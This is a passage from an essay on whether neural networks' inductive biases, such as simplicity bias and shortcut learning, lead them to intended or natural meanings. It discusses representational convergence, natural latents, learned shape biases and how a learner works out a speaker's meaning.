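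In a weaker sense, a bias tracks intentions if it usually leads to the intended rule on the tasks people actually set. The other two premises matter for this weaker sense, but they do not establish the conclusion, because a bias that is often wrong can still be right in most cases. It can also be far better than no bias. In the seven-bit experiments by Mingard and colleagues, a learner that picked at random among the rules fitting its training data did no better than chance on new inputs.

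The premises do support the narrower conclusion that, when a feature simpler than the intended one also predicts the labels, a network having learned a rule is little reason to think that people intended that rule.

### Is the fault in the data?

One objection is that the shortcut comes from the photographs, not the network. People don't learn the word "cow" only from pictures of cows on grass, and the word's wider use rules out grass as part of its meaning, as in Lewis's account of reference. Varied data help networks too, as moving the coin did in CoinRun.

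Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, make this point more generally. Each additional task that a network must perform rules out some of the ways it could represent its inputs. For example, a network could not ignore the cow if it had to name the animal, describe the ground and predict the next frame of a film.

The objection holds when two rules fit the training data equally well, but not when the data already favour the intended rule. In Waterbirds, the bird predicts the labels better than the background does, and Shah and colleagues' networks relied on a simple feature that was sometimes wrong instead of complex ones that never were. A learner that chose the most accurate rule would have done better with the same examples, so the failure is at least partly due to the network.

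More data helps rule out a shortcut only if the new examples separate it from the intended feature. Geirhos and colleagues note that even large and varied real-world datasets usually contain many opportunities for shortcuts. To separate two features deliberately, someone has to have thought of both. Some alternatives can't be ruled out by any amount of present-day data. For example, "cow-shaped until 2030 and camel-shaped afterwards" agrees with "cow-shaped" on every photograph that anyone could take today. Data can therefore narrow the options, but the learner needs a bias to choose among those that remain.

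### The shortcuts that nobody notices

People investigate a network's preference for simple rules much more when it causes a failure than when it leads to the right answer, so known shortcuts are a poor guide to how often simplicity misleads. The same preference may also be why networks generalise at all. Huh and colleagues cite Goldblum and colleagues (2023), among others, for the view that networks implicitly favour simple solutions that fit the data. The seven-bit experiments support this view when the target rule is itself simple.

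This is a serious objection to treating simplicity bias as a defect. But the successes are also hard to count, because a network can pass an ordinary test using either the intended rule or a shortcut. A classifier with 95% accuracy counts in the bias's favour only if it also passes tests on shifted data. Results from such tests on ordinary photographs are middling. In experiments by Xiao and colleagues, backgrounds from a random class lowered a standard network's accuracy by only six points. The network evidently based most of its answers on something other than the background, though this may have included fur or other local features.

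To find out how often a preference for simple features leads networks to the intended rule, researchers would need tasks chosen without regard to how networks perform on them, with several tests for each on data that differ systematically from the training data. The 20 grammar tasks of Warstadt and colleagues are a small step toward this, but they only test whether networks prefer grammatical or surface features.

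### Rats, students and other learners

Animals, like neural networks, can learn shortcuts. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that seemed to navigate a maze by telling apart subtle shades of colour, which was surprising because rats have poor colour vision. The rats were in fact smelling the paint, and they lost the skill once the researchers controlled for odour. Geirhos and colleagues learned of this through a private communication, so it is better as an illustration than as evidence.

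In an effect psychologists call blocking, an animal that has learned that a flash of light predicts food sometimes fails to learn that a second cue predicts it equally well. This resembles gradient starvation in neural networks. Students take a similar shortcut when they memorise dates for a multiple-choice exam and get a better mark than a classmate who tried to understand the history.

These cases make it unfair to single out machines, but they don't make machine biases a reliable guide to meaning. If anything, they suggest that animal biases are unreliable too. According to Geirhos and colleagues, people recognise objects faster in an expected setting, but losing that setting affects their answers much less than it affects a network's.

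People also have an advantage that has little to do with learning ability, because other people set the tasks. Whatever makes the animal stand out to someone looking at the hundred photographs probably also made the task-setters care about animals. Human biases match human intentions partly because those biases helped form the intentions. The match fails for unusual purposes, such as the surveyor's.

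### Do different networks find the same structure?

If networks with different designs and training data came to represent the world in the same way, that would be some evidence that they had found its natural divisions. Huh and colleagues argue for the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. A representation is the list of numbers a network produces internally for an input, and two networks represent things alike if they treat the same inputs as similar.

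They compared 78 vision models and found that those which could handle more tasks had more similar representations. They then compared vision models with language models, using pictures from Wikipedia and their captions:

1. For each of 1,024 pictures, find the ten other pictures that the vision model represents as most similar.
2. For its caption, find the ten other captions that the language model represents as most similar.
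3. Calculate the share of items that appear in both lists, and average it over all the pictures.

Better language models agreed more with vision models. The highest score was only 0.16, where perfect agreement is 1 and chance is about 0.01. Huh and colleagues leave open whether that counts as strong alignment.

They also prove a result about an idealised world in which every kind of observation preserves all the information about the underlying events. Certain learners then converge on the same measure of similarity, whether they receive pictures or words. Apart from a constant, it is

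similarity of *a* and *b* = log [*P*(*a* and *b* together) / (*P*(*a*) × *P*(*b*))]

If cows and grass appeared together three times as often as they would by chance, their similarity would be log 3, or about 1.1. A perfectly converged network would place cows near grass because the two do occur together. This placement reflects a fact about the world, but it doesn't determine whether the word "cow" names the animal or the grass.

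### Tests of the convergence

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found two ways for measured agreement between networks to rise without convergence. On some measures, representations with more dimensions score higher by chance. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper networks have more chances of a good match.

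To correct for both, they shuffled the data so that captions no longer belonged to their pictures, and recorded the best scores that these mismatched pairs reached. They then calculated

corrected score = (observed score − threshold) / (1 − threshold)

where the threshold is a score that mismatched pairs rarely exceed, and anything below it counts as zero. On a common measure that compares all the pictures at once, the correlation between a language model's ability and its agreement with vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For shared nearest neighbours, it stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks are converging on which things are close to each other, but not on the distances between them.

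Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, argue that even the shared neighbours reflect only broad categories. Among a thousand pictures, the nearest neighbours of a car may be only loosely related to it, because nothing closer is available. Among millions, the nearest neighbour may be a car in the same pose for a vision model, but a caption about the same make for a language model. When the collection grew from 1,024 to 15 million items, agreement between one vision model and one language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models, or of language models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62. When the number of neighbours grew with the collection, agreement between pictures and text stayed stable, which Koepke and colleagues say is expected when models learn from overlapping internet data.

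In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) trace much of this unresolved dispute to the choice of test, since matching ten neighbours among millions is a stricter standard than matching ten among a thousand. They also found that the correction for the best match can itself remove the trend in overall agreement. When they compared fixed layers instead, corrected agreement still tended to rise with the size of the language model.

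### Shared data and shared biases

Convergence alone would not show that networks had found natural divisions, because they may agree for other reasons. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, tested two of these reasons by training pairs of small networks. In one set of experiments, they varied how much training data the two networks shared. In another, both networks saw the same images of coloured shapes and digits, but what they were trained to name varied. One might learn to name the shape and the other the digit, or both might learn to name every attribute.

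The similarity between two networks generally rose with the overlap in their data, and it rose with the overlap in their labels even when the images were identical. It tracked overlap most closely when data and label overlap increased together. Networks are therefore similar partly because of what people train them to do. The experiments cannot establish how much this explains the similarity between large models, because all the networks were small and each pair had the same architecture.

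Networks may also converge because they share biases. Huh and colleagues list simplicity bias as a cause of convergence, because it would steer large networks towards the same simple representations. It would also steer them towards the same shortcuts. The three types of network that Scimeca and colleagues tested all relied mainly on colour, and Shah and colleagues found that groups of ten networks all made the same mistakes. Agreement between networks is therefore weak evidence that any of them has avoided a shortcut. Huh and colleagues also limit their claim to systems that perform many tasks, and accept that a specialised system may do well with shortcuts.

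A philosophical objection applies even if the convergence is complete. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, draw on what the philosopher Jerry Fodor called the disjunction problem. Suppose dogs produce a certain state in an animal's brain, and horses sometimes produce it in poor light. The state might represent dogs, with occasional errors, or it might represent "dog, or horse in poor light" without error. Its correlation with dogs and horses doesn't determine which, and the same question could remain even if two networks shared exactly the same state. Landau and Keren favour theories in which what a state represents depends on what it does for the rest of the system.

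### Natural abstractions

John Wentworth has proposed a similar idea, the natural abstraction hypothesis. In *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth (2021) hypothesizes that the information about a physical system that matters far away from it fits into a short summary, that these summaries are the concepts people ordinarily use, and that a wide range of learners would arrive at roughly the same ones. A reader commenting on the hypothesis distinguished the claim that these concepts are useful to many learners from the claim that they are the only useful ones, and argued that only the second would guarantee that a machine uses the same concepts as people.

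Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove when one learner's concept must be translatable into another's. Let *X*₁ and *X*₂ be two parts of the world and Λ a summary of them. The summary is a "natural latent" if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: once Λ is known, *X*₁ carries no further information about *X*₂.
- Redundancy: either part alone is enough to work out Λ.

The temperature of a gas is an example. It can be determined from any large portion of the gas, and two distant portions have nothing else in common. The theorem applies when two learners make the same predictions about *X*₁ and *X*₂ and both their summaries satisfy mediation. If one learner's summary also satisfies redundancy, it can always be calculated from the other learner's summary, and no other kind of summary has this guarantee.

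In the hundred photographs, let *X*₁ be the animal and *X*₂ the ground. Either one reveals whether the scene is "cow on grass" or "camel on sand", so if the remaining details are unrelated, the type of scene is a natural latent. The theorem guarantees that two learners would share this latent, but "cow-shaped" and "green below" predict it equally well. In a wider set of scenes, where cows also stand on sand, the animal and the ground could each be a separate natural latent, with its own scattered parts as evidence. A learner might then have both concepts and still not know which one the label names.

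### A separate verdict on natural properties

Machine biases favour natural properties in the coarse sense that networks avoid most unnatural rules. Even with random weights, networks produce simple rules far more often than irregular ones. Without a shared preference for regularity, learners would have no reason to agree on cases outside their training data. The inputs also partly explain why networks avoid unnatural rules, since a network that sees only a photograph cannot apply "grue", which depends on when an object is observed.

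Which ordinary property a network relies on depends on factors other than how natural the property is. Teney and colleagues shifted a network's reliance from the digit towards the photograph by changing its activation function. Hermann and colleagues made networks rely more on a circle's colour by enlarging the circle. Neither change made any property more or less natural, so a bias that tracked naturalness would have stayed the same in both cases.

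The answer for natural meanings therefore differs from the answer for intended ones. A bias towards simple rules roughly filters out gerrymandered properties, but it doesn't rank the natural ones by how natural they are. A finer test would need a measure of naturalness, which nobody has.

### Biases that networks can learn

The argument so far has been about biases that come from a network's design and training method. Networks can also acquire biases from earlier tasks, and these biases may carry information about what people tend to mean.

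Children usually extend a new name to objects of the same shape, not the same colour or material. In a 2002 study, 17-month-olds developed this shape bias after spending seven weeks learning four invented names, each used for objects that shared a shape but differed in colour and material. Feinman and Lake (2018), in *Learning Inductive Biases with Simple Neural Networks*, trained networks in a similar way. They then presented an object with a new shape, colour and texture, along with three candidates that each matched it in one of these respects. A single example doesn't establish whether a new word refers to shape, colour or texture, so the network's choice reveals its bias.

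| Network | Chose shape before training | Training | Chose shape afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple network, given coded features | 35% | 3 examples of each of 4 categories | 80% |
| Convolutional network, given images | 38% | 6 examples of each of 8 categories | 75% |

Colour and texture varied at random among training objects with the same name, so the examples clearly showed the networks which kind of feature usually determines a name. The networks then applied this to a new word whose meaning was ambiguous. Networks trained on colour-based categories developed a colour bias instead, and needed less data to do so. A learned bias thus matches the teacher's intentions if the new word depends on the same kind of feature as the old ones. The networks' original preference for easy features still affects how much training they need.

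Researchers can also give a network a bias of their choosing. McCoy and Griffiths (2023), in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, used meta-learning, which adjusts a network's starting weights over many related tasks so that it can learn the next one quickly. Their tasks were artificial languages, such as "one or more copies of AB", drawn from a probability model that favoured languages with short definitions in a chosen set of building blocks. The resulting network learned new languages from nearly as few examples as a symbolic program with this preference built in. An otherwise identical network with ordinary starting weights needed about ten times as many examples as the program.

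The trained network still preferred simple rules, but they were simple in a language that the researchers had picked. This weakens the argument that a preference for simple rules leads networks to learn unintended ones. If people could give a network their own sense of what is simple, the simplest rule for the network would more often be the one they intended.

*Linking Rapid Learning to Compositional Structure in Neural Networks* (Tenenbaum and McCoy, November 2026) looks at how starting weights might store such preferences. It uses W. V. Quine's example of someone who points to a rabbit and says "gavagai". The word could mean "rabbit", "rabbit ear" or "rabbit whisker", and people favour the whole object. The experiments used simpler material, such as repeating pairs of numbers. The researchers trained separate networks from one meta-learned starting point to produce "1 5", "2 6" and "2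 5". Adding the weights of the first two networks and subtracting those of the third gave a network that produced "1 6" without being trained to.

This suggests that a good starting point organizes the likely rules so that a few examples are enough to find the right one. It doesn't show that a network can acquire the preference for whole objects, or that this organization makes learning fast.

### Interpreting a speaker

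Someone learning a word from another person's use of it faces the same problem as the network with the hundred photographs. Suppose a speaker has said "cow" fifty times, always about a cow on grass, and the learner assumes each word has the simplest meaning that fits. If green ground is simpler than cow for that learner, the learner will conclude that "cow" means green ground. Fifty more examples from the same field will not correct the mistake, because they fit both meanings.

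Hearing a cow on sand called "cow" helps a learner tell whether the word means the animal or green ground. Suppose the learner starts out thinking the word is 1,000 times as likely to mean green ground as the animal, and the speaker applies words correctly 95% of the time. The speaker is then 0.95 / 0.05 = 19 times as likely to call a cow on sand "cow" if the word means the animal rather than green ground.

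| Cows on sand that the speaker calls "cow" | Odds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 to 1 for green ground |
| 1 | 53 to 1 for green ground |
| 2 | 2.8 to 1 for green ground |
| 3 | 6.9 to 1 for the animal |

Three well-chosen examples can therefore overcome a strong bias, as long as the learner has considered the right meaning. A learner that shared the speaker's sense of simplicity would not need the examples. Similarly, Wentworth and Lorell note that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, and infer that babies must do nearly all the work of finding candidate meanings before they hear the word.

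Some meanings are harder to separate by pointing. A healthy rabbit always has ears, so no ordinary sighting of a rabbit will distinguish "rabbit" from "rabbit ear". The learner has to see how the word combines with other words. If the speaker looks at a single rabbit and counts one gavagai, the word doesn't mean "ear".

The speaker's mistakes raise a different difficulty. Suppose the speaker sometimes calls a horse a cow because horses look like cows at dusk. The rule "cow, or horse at dusk" then fits the speaker's judgements better than "cow" does. After enough judgements, the longer rule gives the shorter total description, as it did for the reporter that copied people's mistakes, and a learner that looks for the best overall fit will treat the speaker's errors as part of the meaning.

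To separate a speaker's errors from her meaning, the learner needs to know what she does next. If a farmer calls an animal a cow, then walks up to it, sees a horse and takes the word back, she shows that she didn't mean "cow" to include horses at dusk. Her purposes are evidence too. If she says "the cows have got out" and goes to fetch them, that suggests she means the animals rather than the grass.
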